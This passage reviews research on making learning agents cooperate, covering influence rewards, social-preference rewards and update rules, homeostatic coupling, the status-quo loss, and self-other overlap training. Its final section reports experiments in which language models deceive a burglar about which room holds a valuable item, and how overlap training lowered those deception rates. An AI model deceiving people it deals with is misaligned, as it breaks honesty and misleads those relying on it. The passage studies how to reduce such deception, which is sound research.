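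To calculate influence, an agent needs to predict the others. Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a module that learns to predict everyone's next action, a second set of network layers that shares the agent's image processing. Their experiments allow a rough separation of the effects of this architectural addition and the reward. Agents that trained the module without the influence reward did better than the baseline, presumably because predicting others improved the shared layers. Adding the reward consistently raised the group's total further. The reward also worked without the module, when the program read the other agents' action probabilities directly from their policies.

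| Total reward | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, reading others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, with the predictive module | 392 | 588 |

These were strong results in 2018, although neither version of influence beat inequity aversion in both games. The module makes it possible to compute the reward from observed actions and slightly improves learning on its own, but most of the incentive to coordinate comes from the reward.

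In another experiment, agents earned the influence reward only through messages. Receivers chose actions based only on their own environmental reward, so they had no reason to follow messages that didn't help them. Agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. The senders' influence was useful because receivers could ignore them, even though the senders' objective didn't include anyone's welfare.

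### One preference, two places

Mohamed and colleagues kept the familiar preferences but changed where the agents got their information. During training, each agent sees the others' observations and actions, but not their rewards. It learns a model fᵢ of its own reward and applies it to what happens to agent j:

r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′),

where oⱼ′ is j's next observation. The result estimates what agent i would have earned in j's place. In the main experiments all agents have the same reward function, so it also estimates j's actual reward.

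The first method, Self-Referenced Reward (SRR), adds a social term to the reward:

uᵢ = rᵢ + Fᵢ(xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₙ).

Here xᵢⱼ is agent i's running assessment of how j is doing, and F is the benevolent or inequity-averse term. PPO then trains both the policy and the critic on uᵢ.

The second method, Self-Referenced Advantage (SRA), leaves the reward and the critic unchanged. Agent i uses its own critic Vᵢ to judge whether things went better than expected for agent j:

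δᵢⱼ = r̂ᵢⱼ + γVᵢ(oⱼ′) − Vᵢ(oⱼ).

It adds up these errors over later steps, in the way PPO computes an ordinary advantage, and rescales the result to get a score qᵢⱼ. For a benevolent agent, the number that multiplies ∇ log π in the policy update becomes

Ψᵢ = qᵢᵢ + w · (average of qᵢⱼ over the others).

If agent i pulls the lever in Escape Room and others get out, its own score falls but theirs rise. With enough weight on the others' scores, agent i becomes more likely to pull the lever.

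For inequity aversion, the update is

Ψᵢ = wᵢᵢqᵢᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼqᵢⱼ.

The weight wᵢⱼ is b/(N − 1) if i is ahead of j and −a/(N − 1) if i is behind, and wᵢᵢ is whatever makes the weights sum to 1.

Mohamed and colleagues describe SRA as a rule for assigning credit across agents, not as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a fixed social objective. One reason is that the critic has learned what agent i can expect under i's own policy, but SRA uses it to evaluate situations in which j acts. Errors in its estimate of j's current situation would not bias the update, since i's action cannot change that situation, but errors in its estimate of j's next situation can, because i's action may have affected it. Another reason is that rescaling changes how much each agent's rewards count from one batch to the next. An appendix gives a weaker explanation, that the cross scores depend on j's action and not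 on i's. If i's action had no effect on them, they would average out of the update.

### Where the two methods agree

In a one-step game, the two placements are nearly the same. If the reward model is accurate and nobody rescales the scores, a benevolent SRA agent's update in the prisoner's dilemma averages to the same −1 + 2w as when the preference is in the reward, because the critic's estimates are constants and drop out.

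Inequity aversion also gives the same weights in the reward as in the learning rule. If agent 1 is ahead, its reward after the guilt penalty is r₁ − b(r₁ − r₂), which equals (1 − b)r₁ + br₂. SRA puts the same weights, 1 − b and b, on the two agents' scores. The same algebra works for envy and for any number of agents.

The two placements have different effects over time. Suppose one of two agents is ahead by 10 and b is 0.05. With the preference in the reward, the lead reduces that agent's reward by 0.5 at every step until the gap narrows, so the agent has a continuing reason to narrow it. With the preference in the update, the lead only determines how much weight each agent's error gets. If both agents' outcomes are as expected, both errors are zero and the lead has no effect.

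### Results in the three games

Mohamed and colleagues tested five agents in Escape Room and Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest. They tuned each method on three random seeds, then trained it from scratch on eight new ones. The baselines were plain PPO and agents that received the others' true rewards. The table shows the versions with the highest total return in tuning. The inequity-averse SRR agents also use a look-ahead, which adds the critic's estimate of j's future to the assessment of how j is doing.

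| Method | Escape Room, total (best possible 17) | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, poorest agent | Clean Up, Nash welfare | Commons Harvest, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 37 | 211 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 70 | 657 |
| Benevolence in the reward (SRR) | 0.0 | 1,512 | 0 | 85 | −1,604 |
| Benevolence in the update (SRA) | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 214 | 416 |
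| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | 178 | −1,935 |
| Inequity aversion in the reward (SRR) | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 270 | 271 |
| Inequity aversion in the update (SRA) | 0.0 | 590 | 40 | 102 | 212 |

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' returns. It equals the ordinary average if all agents earn the same, and is far below that average if any agent earns almost nothing.

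In Clean Up, the benevolent agents with true rewards collected about 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. The inequity-averse SRR agents collected 12% fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost evenly, so their Nash welfare equals their average return of 270. Benevolence in the update raised the poorest agent's return to 83, but the two poorest still did 89% of the cleaning.

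Inequity aversion worked better in the reward than in the learning rule in all three games. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to SRA agents not being penalized for staying ahead. Escape Room suggests a further problem, because the tuned SRA agents there had an envy weight of zero and so put no weight on the scores of anyone ahead of them. An agent at the lever is behind those leaving through the door, so its update includes what it loses by pulling the lever but not what the others gain.

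Benevolence doesn't have this problem because it adds outcomes without comparing them. It worked better in the learning rule than in the reward in Escape Room and Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, one version produced more apples and the other divided them more evenly. The reward version failed in Escape Room because agents that never escaped had no rewards from which to learn the value of escaping. SRA partly avoids this difficulty because its scores include the critic's estimates. In Commons Harvest, the total return of −1,604 varied enormously between runs, and only fines from the beam can push returns that low.

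The update has its own weakness in large groups. SRA averages the other agents' scores, so an action's effect on any one of them counts less as the group grows. With twelve agents, benevolent SRA failed completely in Escape Room, while inequity-averse SRR still reached the optimum.

The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of placement. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the two methods separately, so the methods differ in their social weights and sometimes in their PPO settings. They also did not test most of their explanations directly. The large, repeated failure of inequity aversion in the update is more convincing than the smaller differences in Clean Up.

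### Seeing only part of the map

In the main experiments, every agent sees the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that see only a 15-by-15 window around themselves. Benevolent SRA agents still collected about 1,280 apples in Clean Up without memory, and 1,725 with it. The inequity-averse SRR agents, which had shared very evenly, collected none without memory and about 400 with it.

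The problem came from the look-ahead, not from the agents' estimates of the others' rewards, which still correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 or more. With the full map, the look-ahead had corrected for the fact that an agent looks poor just after cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for it. With a small window, the critic has to value a part of the map that the agent may never have seen from that position. An agent that dislikes being ahead then responds to gaps that don't exist.

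Two further tests support this explanation. The SRR agents did slightly better without the look-ahead, collecting 111 apples. Inequity-averse agents with access to the true rewards collected 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it. A bad estimate in the reward affects both the policy and the critic, whereas in SRA it affects only the policy update.

### What the placement changes

A designer can also put a preference between the reward and the update. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) calculate each agent's utility from all agents' returns, with one parameter for altruism and another for fairness. This utility replaces the agent's own return in training both the policy and the critic.

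Such a design can be rewritten as a reward. If uₜ is the number that replaces the return at step t, the agent could instead receive a reward of uₜ − γuₜ₊₁ at that step. As with potentials, the later terms cancel when the discounted rewards are summed, leaving uₜ. For SRA, a reward of Ψₜ − γΨₜ₊₁ likewise produces the same policy updates in a policy gradient method without a critic.

SRA is therefore reward-equivalent in the weak sense that some sequence of rewards would produce the same updates. But no fixed rule assigns those rewards to events, because they depend on the agent's critic, its reward model and the scores in the latest batch. All of these change during training, so the same event can earn different amounts at different times. The method of Wei and colleagues does use a fixed rule, but it can apply that rule only after the episode ends. SRR without the look-ahead approaches a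 fixed reward function as its reward model becomes accurate. The look-ahead prevents this because it adds to the reward the output of a critic that is itself learning to predict that reward.

Both SRR and SRA need information about how others are doing, and both use the social term only in training. The finished policy chooses actions from its own observation without calculating anyone's welfare. An SRR agent's critic predicts a return that includes the social term, while an SRA agent's critic predicts only the agent's own rewards. Someone who inspected the SRA agent's reward function and critic would therefore find nothing prosocial, even if the agent had learned to pull the lever to its own disadvantage.

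That makes it hard to say whether an SRA agent has a prosocial motive. It has no fixed social objective, but gains to others directly reinforce its actions, and in the one-step prisoner's dilemma its average update matches that of an agent with an explicitly social reward. LOLA also changes the learning rule, but only to increase the agent's own payoff.

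## Agents whose internal needs are coupled

The motive of Yoshida and Man's food-sharing Possessor is also hard to classify, because its reward comes from the state of its own simulated body. That state is coupled to the Partner's hunger. Whether this coupling amounts to a reward for the Partner's welfare depends on how such a body generates reward.

### Reward from a body's needs

Organisms keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within a range they can survive, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a source of reward. Each regulated quantity has a set point, its ideal value. The drive D measures how far the agent's internal state is from its set points, and the agent earns reward when the drive falls:

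r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

The constant β only scales the reward. Suppose the drive is the square of the agent's energy, the set point is 0, and β is 100. Food that raises energy from −0.5 to −0.4 then gives a reward of 100 × (0.25 − 0.16) = 9. The same food gives a reward of 1 if it raises energy from −0.1 to 0, and −1 if the agent was already at its set point.

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, stress that this reward arises inside the agent's body, whereas reward is usually treated as coming from the environment. They trained simulated four-legged animals with PPO, which raises the discounted sum of rewards in the same way wherever the rewards come from.

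The body can still affect behavior when the reward function stays the same. Yoshida and colleagues gave their animals the same reward function but different metabolisms, and the animals developed different feeding patterns. One metabolism kept a nutrient constant whatever the animal ate. The researchers note that this is mathematically equivalent to ignoring the nutrient's distance from its set point, so a designer could have produced the same effect by changing the drive instead.

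Keramati and Gutkin give a similar equivalence in their account of overeating. They suppose that very tasty food brings an extra reward T regardless of hunger. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point, this bonus changes the reward for a portion of size K exactly as much as raising the animal's set point by T/(2K) would, or making the animal underestimate its own energy by T/(2K). A change to the body, or to how the agent perceives it, can therefore have the same effect as a reward bonus.

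### Four versions of the Possessor

In the food-sharing experiment, each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1 per step and stays there until the agent gets food. Eating sets the Possessor's energy to High, and passing sets the Partner's energy to High. The Partner has no actions. An episode ends once either agent has been Low for ten steps in a row.

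Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions, with 20 runs of each. In the coupled conditions its drive was

D = D_own + 0.5 · D_partner.

| Condition | Possessor observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts towards the Possessor's | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
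| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes food more selectively, when the Partner is Low |

The size of the drives explains the difference between the last two rows. A Low agent's drive exceeds a High agent's by about 2.94. A High Possessor that passes takes a 10% risk of dropping to Low, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. The Partner's drive counts at half weight, so feeding a Low Partner reduces the coupled drive by 1.47. Feeding a High Partner only removes a 10% risk of dropping to Low, an expected reduction of 0.15. Counting just the next step, passing is better if the Partner is Low with a probability above about 11%. A Possessor that sees the Partner's energy can wait until the Partner is Low. One that can't see it has to pass often, because an unfed Partner that was High has a 19% chance of being Low after two steps.

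In two larger environments, too, helping developed only when the agents' internal needs were coupled. In the first, a corridor with five positions, the Possessor had to fetch food at one end and carry it to a Partner trapped at the other. In the second, both agents moved around an open field, and an agent that ran too low on energy or had an accident could not move until the other fed it.

In these experiments the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy. Yoshida and Man then made it infer the energy from an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed random network computes from an agent's internal state. Both agents have the same fixed network. The Possessor therefore trained a decoder on itself, learning to recover its own energy from its own expression, and applied this decoder to the Partner. (The coupling then responds to the need a partner displays, which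 may differ from the need it has.)

The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the corridor after training, with 95% confidence intervals. In the cognitive and full conditions shown here, the Possessor also observed the decoded energy.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
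| Full empathy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats survives for about 333 steps, so the cognitive Possessors gave theirs almost no help. Training the decoder made little difference to these Possessors because the decoded need did not affect their reward. With coupling, a trained decoder helped, especially in the full condition. Yoshida and Man did not expect the untrained decoder to work at all, and it didn't in the simpler food-sharing environment. They suggest that it may have worked in the corridor because energy values there are continuous. Perhaps even a random decoder's output changes enough with the Partner's energy to give the Possessor a usable signal.

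### What coupling does to the objective

The coupled reward already splits into two parts at each step:

r = β(fall in D_own) + 0.5 · β(fall in D_partner)

The first part is what the Possessor would earn without coupling. The second is half of what the Partner would earn if it were a homeostatic learner with the same β. Together they are the weighted sum of rewards from the previous section, with w = 0.5.

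Summing over time shows what the agent learns to achieve. Leaving out β, the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

Unlike the potentials in shaping, the later drives don't cancel completely, because each one appears twice in the return, with an extra factor of γ the second time. Since the agent can't change D₀, it maximises its return by minimising the discounted sum of its later drives.

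Keramati and Gutkin proved this for a single animal, and they list social rewards among the cases their theory does not yet cover. The extension to a partner is in neither their paper nor Yoshida and Man's, but it takes only one substitution. With D = D_own + wD_partner, the return becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹D_own,ₜ − w(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹D_partner,ₜ,

where the sums start at t = 1. Training the agent to raise its return therefore trains it to lower the Partner's need, with weight w relative to its own. In the terms used so far, the coupling is a social preference. It is reward-equivalent in the strongest sense, because Yoshida and Man implement it as a change to the reward function. The affective Possessor has the same inputs, network and learning rule as the uncoupled one.

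The reward also has a hidden relation to potential-based shaping. One can rewrite it, again without β, as

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = −(1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁ + (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁).

The last bracket is the shaping bonus for a potential of −D. This bonus rewards the Possessor as soon as it feeds the Partner but does not change which policy is best. The other term, a small penalty for whatever need remains, provides the lasting incentive. At γ = 0.99, the value Yoshida and Man use, the penalty is 1% of the drive at each step. At γ = 1 the penalty disappears and, as Keramati and Gutkin point out, the agent gets the same total reward for any path between two internal states, even one that endangers its life.

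A well-fed, uncoupled Possessor loses nothing when the Partner starves and the episode ends, so the ending alone gives it no reason to help. If the episode ends at step T, the final drive enters the sum with weight γᵀ⁻¹, exactly as if the drive stayed at that level forever. With coupling, the Partner's final hunger also lowers the Possessor's return, as though that hunger never ended.

### When observation could be enough

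Yoshida and Man conclude that seeing another's need does not produce helping on its own. Their environments made this outcome very likely. In the food-sharing and corridor tasks, the Partner can't return a favour or punish neglect, so an uncoupled Possessor gains nothing from knowing that the Partner is hungry. In the open field, a rescued agent could later rescue its rescuer, but accidents happen only while both agents can move, so an agent is safe from accidents as long as its partner lies immobile.

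In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separated prediction from concern in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where partners can respond to each other. Each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the theory of active inference, agents choose actions by minimising a quantity called expected free energy, which here is mostly the expected payoff with its sign reversed. An agent gives weight λ to its partner's payoff and 1 − λ to its own.

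Three kinds of agent interacted over 100 rounds, with 25 runs per pairing. Selfish agents (λ = 0) never cooperated with each other. Selfish agents that also learned to predict their partners did no better. Agents with the same prediction module and λ = 0.6 cooperated with each other in 95% of rounds. Against a selfish partner, they kept cooperating and earned about 5 less per round.

However, all these agents planned only one round ahead, so predicting a partner's action could not change which action they preferred at λ = 0 or λ = 0.6. At λ = 0, an agent prefers to defect because defecting scores 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. At λ = 0.6, it prefers to cooperate because cooperating scores 3 in either case, while defecting scores 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

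Prediction became useful when agents planned further ahead. At λ = 0.3, agents facing tit-for-tat cooperated in 47% of rounds when they planned one round ahead and in 95% when they planned two. Their own average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. LOLA agents learn to reciprocate for a similar reason. Observation can therefore support cooperation when helping eventually benefits the helper; otherwise, the objective has to include the partner's welfare in some way.

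Albarracin and colleagues call λ a "fixed architectural parameter", although it multiplies the partner's payoff in the formula the agent uses to rank its actions. "Architectural" here means that λ doesn't change during play, which doesn't distinguish it from a social preference.

### A planner that scores only itself

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) makes a stronger case for calling coupling architectural. Sanyal rebuilt the contrast between observing and coupling in a program small enough to inspect completely. The agent does not learn. It predicts how each possible sequence of actions would affect its own internal state, scores each prediction, and follows the sequence with the best score.

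The program extends a single-agent controller from *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026). That controller computes a valence V, which rises as the agent nears its set point, and an arousal A, which grows with prediction errors and bodily demands. After the agent touched a hazard once, the version with valence and arousal planned cautious moves for 90 steps, compared with 5 for the versions without them.

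The social version adds distress, the shortfall of energy below the set point s:

d_self = max(0, s − E_self)

d_other = max(0, s − E_other)

d_coupled = d_self + λ · d_other

E_self and E_other are the agent's estimates of its own and its partner's energy. The program computes valence and arousal from the coupled distress and from errors in predicting the agent's own energy. The planner then adds up

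J = 2.0V − 1.2A − 0.8N − 0.4B

over the predicted steps. N is a sensory signal that persists after a stimulus, and B is the body-budget error. Sanyal contrasts this with a score that has a separate term for the partner's welfare, and says that the agent's coupling is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus".

In the simplest task, the agent has one piece of food and an energy of 0.55, while its partner has an energy of 0.20. Eating the food leaves them with 0.79 and 0.19, and passing it leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44. The agent switches from eating to passing when λ reaches about 0.91. Compared with eating, passing leaves the agent with 0.25 less energy and its partner with 0.25 more, so an agent that maximised its own energy plus λ times its partner's would switch at 1.

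Sanyal also used a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right and a hazard in between. The agent planned ten steps ahead in an 18-step episode. Without coupling, it fetched the food and ate it, even when it had access to the partner's energy. With coupling, it carried the food across and gave it to the partner at step 9. This raised the partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowered the agent's from 0.745 to 0.605.

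Sanyal used three interventions, called lesions, to test whether the coupling caused the helping. A sham lesion, which left the coupling intact, changed nothing. Switching the coupling off ended the helping in both tasks, and so did feeding it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. Sanyal reran each condition with 64 random seeds and got identical results, as expected, since the program has no randomness. The results are exact for the settings tested, but the repetitions add no evidence about other settings.

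When energy use in the corridor was low, the agent helped at every tested coupling strength from λ = 0.25 to λ = 1. When it was medium or high, the agent never helped, even at λ = 1, so an agent can have a strong prosocial motive without producing a prosocial outcome.

### Is the coupling a bonus under another name?

Sanyal reports how much each part of the score contributes to the choice between passing and eating. The table gives the score for passing minus the score for eating, so the agent passes when the total is positive. The sensory signal contributes nothing in either case.

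| | Valence | Arousal | Body budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coupling | −0.500 | +0.150 | −0.050 | −0.400 |
| Coupling at λ = 0.95 | −0.100 | +0.208 | −0.031 | +0.077 |
| Change | +0.400 | +0.058 | +0.019 | +0.477 |

The starting energies, planner and score weights are the same in both cases. Coupling alone raises the total from −0.400 to +0.077, by making the partner's distress affect what the agent counts as a good internal state.

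In one place, the partner's distress even appears in the score as a separate term. Sanyal's list of symbols defines B as the coupled distress, whereas in the earlier controller it measured only the agent's own budget. Substituting the definition gives

−0.4B = −0.4 · d_self − 0.4λ · d_other.

The last term penalizes the partner's distress, with a weight of 0.38 at λ = 0.95. But the body budget accounts for only 0.019 of the change in the total. Most of the change comes through valence, which also depends on the coupled distress.

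Sanyal's best reply is that the partner's state acts earlier, on the agent's homeostatic error, and that cutting this route stops the helping but leaves the planner intact. These lesions show that the coupling causes the helping and that the helping depends on correct information about the partner, but they can't show that the coupling differs from a welfare bonus. Deleting an explicit bonus would also stop the helping without affecting the planner, and a bonus computed from incorrect information about the partner's energy would fail in the same way.

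The numbers provide better support for Sanyal. If coupling only added λ times a fixed bonus, the total would rise in a straight line from −0.400 at λ = 0 to +0.077 at λ = 0.95, crossing zero at about 0.80. The actual switch is at 0.91, so the coupling must interact with the rest of the agent's state.

The equations contain one such interaction. The agent predicts its next energy by subtracting a multiple of the coupled distress from its current estimate. When the partner is hungry, the prediction is lower, so the true energy exceeds it by more and the agent corrects its estimate of its own energy upwards. An ordinary welfare bonus would not change that estimate. But Keramati and Gutkin's overeating example shows that misjudging one's own energy can be equivalent to a bonus. Measuring how much the difference matters would require running an agent with an explicit welfare term through the same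 tasks, and Sanyal does not report that comparison.

The coupling is a social preference because the score depends on the partner's welfare, though Sanyal is right that the score is not the old score plus a fixed multiple of that welfare. A planner that added the change coupling makes to each plan's score as an extra term would choose the same actions. The two are equivalent in behaviour, since nothing in the program learns.

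Sanyal's agent and Yoshida and Man's use the coupling at different times. Sanyal's agent calculates its partner's distress each time it plans, so it stops helping as soon as someone cuts the connection. Yoshida and Man's affective Possessor uses the coupled drive only to compute reward during training. Setting w to zero after training would not change its policy, so it would keep passing food until further training taught it to stop.

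## Two auxiliary losses: repeating the last move, and representing others like oneself

An auxiliary loss acts only during training, like the coupling in Yoshida and Man's experiment, but it does not act through the reward. Two such losses have made agents cooperate more or deceive less, although neither contains a term for anyone else's welfare. The status-quo loss changes how likely an agent is to repeat its last move, and the self-other overlap loss penalises a network for representing itself and others differently.

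### Imagining that nothing changes

Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the running example. They attribute mutual defection to brief episodes of exploitation, in which one agent defects against a cooperator and gets 0. If agents acted as though each situation would last, the exploited agent would soon defect too. Exploitation would then no longer benefit the exploiter, leaving the agents to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

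The status-quo loss puts this idea into the training. At step t, the agent calculates the return it would get if both agents repeated their last actions κ times before play went on as it really did:

R̂ₜ = [(1 − γ^κ)/(1 − γ)] · rₜ₋₁ + γ^κ · Rₜ

Here rₜ₋₁ is the agent's own reward from the last round and Rₜ is its real return from step t. The fraction is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, with one term for each repeated round. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 10 it is about 6.51, and γ^κ is about 0.35. The last reward therefore counts 6.51 times, while everything that really happens next counts about a third as much as usual. (In their own prisoner's dilemma experiments, Badjatiya and colleagues set γ to 0.96 and drew κ at random from 1 to 10 at each step.)

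The agent then adds a second term to its ordinary policy gradient:

∇ log π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ) × [R̂ₜ − b(sₜ)]

The state sₜ is the pair of actions from the last round, aₜ₋₁ is the agent's own action in that pair, and b is a baseline. The agent becomes more likely to repeat its last action in that state if the bracketed term is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Badjatiya and colleagues describe the baseline as a way to reduce noise, which is all it does in an ordinary policy gradient. Here it does more. The state already fixes which action the update refers to, so the baseline doesn't average out, and it decides whether repeating that action looks good or bad. Suppose b is the critic's usual estimate V(sₜ) of the real return, and the estimate is accurate. The bracket then averages

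(1 − γ^κ) · [rₜ₋₁/(1 − γ) − V(sₜ)].

The agent learns to repeat itself when receiving the last reward forever would beat what it currently expects. (If b were instead an accurate estimate of the imagined return, the bracket would average zero and the loss would teach nothing.)

Early in training, when both agents still act at random, each expects −1.5 per round, or −15 in total at γ = 0.9. With κ = 10, the four possible situations give these values:

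| Last round | Agent's reward | Average imagined return | After subtracting the baseline | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −1 | −11.74 | +3.26 | Keeps cooperating |
| Only the other defected | −3 | −24.77 | −9.77 | Switches to defecting |
| Only this agent defected | 0 | −5.23 | +9.77 | Keeps defecting |
| Both defected | −2 | −18.26 | −3.26 | Switches to cooperating |

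The calculation is not in the paper, but it follows from the formula. The resulting strategy is Pavlov, which Babes and colleagues built into their learner's starting values.

The table supports only half of Badjatiya and colleagues' explanation. The exploited agent does switch to defecting, as they say, but the exploiter becomes more inclined to keep exploiting, because it imagines ten more rounds with a payoff of 0. Exploitation stops benefiting the exploiter only because the other agent starts defecting too.

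Once the agents settle into the same outcome every round, whether mutual cooperation or mutual defection, V(sₜ) equals rₜ₋₁/(1 − γ) and the extra push disappears. The ordinary reward then determines whether the outcome lasts, so the loss seems mainly to affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

### What the status-quo learners did

Over 20 runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners ended up at about −2.0 per round. Pairs of status-quo learners reached about −1.0, the payoff for mutual cooperation, with almost no variation between runs. A version of LOLA that estimates its gradients from sampled play reached −1.2. LOLA needs access to the other agent's policy, whereas the status-quo learner needs only its own rewards and both agents' actions. Allowing longer imagined repetitions made cooperation develop faster, up to a maximum κ of about 10.

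Status-quo learners also coordinated on the better outcome in a repeated stag hunt. They learned to choose almost at random, which is the safe way to play, in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. With ordinary learners and LOLA agents, one player tended to beat the other consistently.

Badjatiya and colleagues also tried the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a three-by-three grid that holds one coin at a time. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Over time, each agent averages 0.5 points if both take only their own colour and −0.5 if both try to take everything.

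An agent in this game moves on a grid, so "repeat your last action" has no useful meaning until someone defines cooperation and defection. Badjatiya and colleagues let randomly acting agents play first, and trained a network to predict both agents' rewards and the coin's colour from the three states before each reward. They sorted the network's features into two clusters and trained a separate policy on each. In tests with the red agent alone, one policy took 8.4% of the blue coins and the other took 99.4%. The status-quo learner then chose at each step which policy to follow.

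With this preparation, status-quo agents almost never took the other agent's coins, while ordinary learners were as likely to take a coin of the other's colour as one of their own. But the paper describes the two ready-made policies only for the status-quo agents, so part of their advantage may come from having a simpler choice to learn. The preparation also used both agents' rewards, so in this game the method did use some information about how the partner was doing.

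### The status-quo loss as a reward

Because the status-quo loss acts on the probability of an action, it converts into a reward. Badjatiya and colleagues do not make the conversion, but it is short. Let c be the value of the bracket, and suppose a designer pays the agent a bonus B whenever it repeats its last action a in state s. The designer credits the bonus to that action alone, not to earlier ones. Since the agent repeats the action with probability π(a | s), the bonus adds on average

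π(a | s) × B × ∇ log π(a | s)

to the policy gradient. If B = c/π(a | s), the two probabilities cancel and leave c∇ log π(a | s), which is the status-quo update. The loss is therefore reward-equivalent in the sense that a reward would produce the same learning on average.

This reward is odd, however, because it has no fixed amount for a given event. After mutual cooperation in the example above, c is 3.26. An agent that cooperates half the time would receive a bonus of 6.5 for cooperating again. The bonus would be 32.6 if it cooperated only 10% of the time, and 3.6 if it cooperated 90% of the time. The value of c also changes as the critic learns. The reward equivalent of SRA, the update rule of Mohamed and colleagues, has no fixed amount for a given event either. With this bonus, the designer would also have to subtract the discounted next bonus at each step.

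A designer can also describe the same loss without changing the payoffs. The imagined return equals what an agent would collect under the original payoffs in a game where the last pair of actions repeats κ times before anyone can choose again. On this description, the reward function is unchanged, and the designer has changed the environment in which the agent evaluates its last action.

Neither description gives the agent a social preference, because the imagined rewards are its own. Its behaviour is consistent with this. When Badjatiya and colleagues trained a status-quo agent in the Coin Game, it learned to always defect against a partner that always cooperates, and to defect against one that always defects. They count both results as strengths, because the agent exploits a cooperator and avoids being exploited by a defector. Two status-quo agents together still produce a prosocial outcome,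 though neither has a prosocial motive.

### Matching the representations of self and other

The overlap loss comes from research on human empathy. Some extreme altruists, such as people who have donated a kidney to a stranger, show unusually similar brain responses to their own distress and to other people's. People with psychopathic traits show less similarity. *Self-Other Overlap*, a July 2024 post by researchers at AE Studio, proposed training AI systems to have similar internal representations of themselves and others while preserving their performance.

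Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested the idea on language models. They wrote pairs of short prompts that differ in whom they refer to. One prompt gives the model the goal of stealing an item and continues, "If you needed to suggest one room to yourself". The other gives Bob the same goal and refers to suggesting a room to him.

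Each prompt produces a pattern of activations, the numbers that the network's units output. The loss is the average squared difference between the two patterns:

L = average of (A_self − A_other)²

Carauleanu and colleagues measure it in a single hidden layer, at the output of self-attention, which brings in information from earlier words. They then lower the loss by training a small set of added weights while keeping the model's original weights fixed.

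In the test scenario, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room contains a cheap object, such as a plastic fork, and another an expensive one, such as an espresso machine. Only the model knows which object is in which room. The model and Bob both want to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks where it is. Carauleanu and colleagues count naming the room with the cheap object as deception.

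| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

Mistral's scores on a general test barely changed, and the larger models lost a little.

In the first version, presented at a workshop, Carauleanu and colleagues reported different figures for Mistral, a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%. They also used a different loss, which saved computation by comparing the model's output probabilities for the next word instead of its internal activations. Training with this loss also made the activations more similar, cutting their average squared difference across the network from 0.107 to 0.048. The change of loss can't explain why the untrained model's rate differs between versions, but a change in the test prompt might, since in the later version they instructed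 Mistral to begin its answer with "I would".

### How far the honesty carries over

The workshop version has more detailed generalisation tests for Mistral. Carauleanu and colleagues changed the burglar's name, replaced "steal" with "want", or asked which room the model would "mention" to Bob rather than "recommend". Across all seven combinations of these changes, deception fell from 78% to 15% on average.

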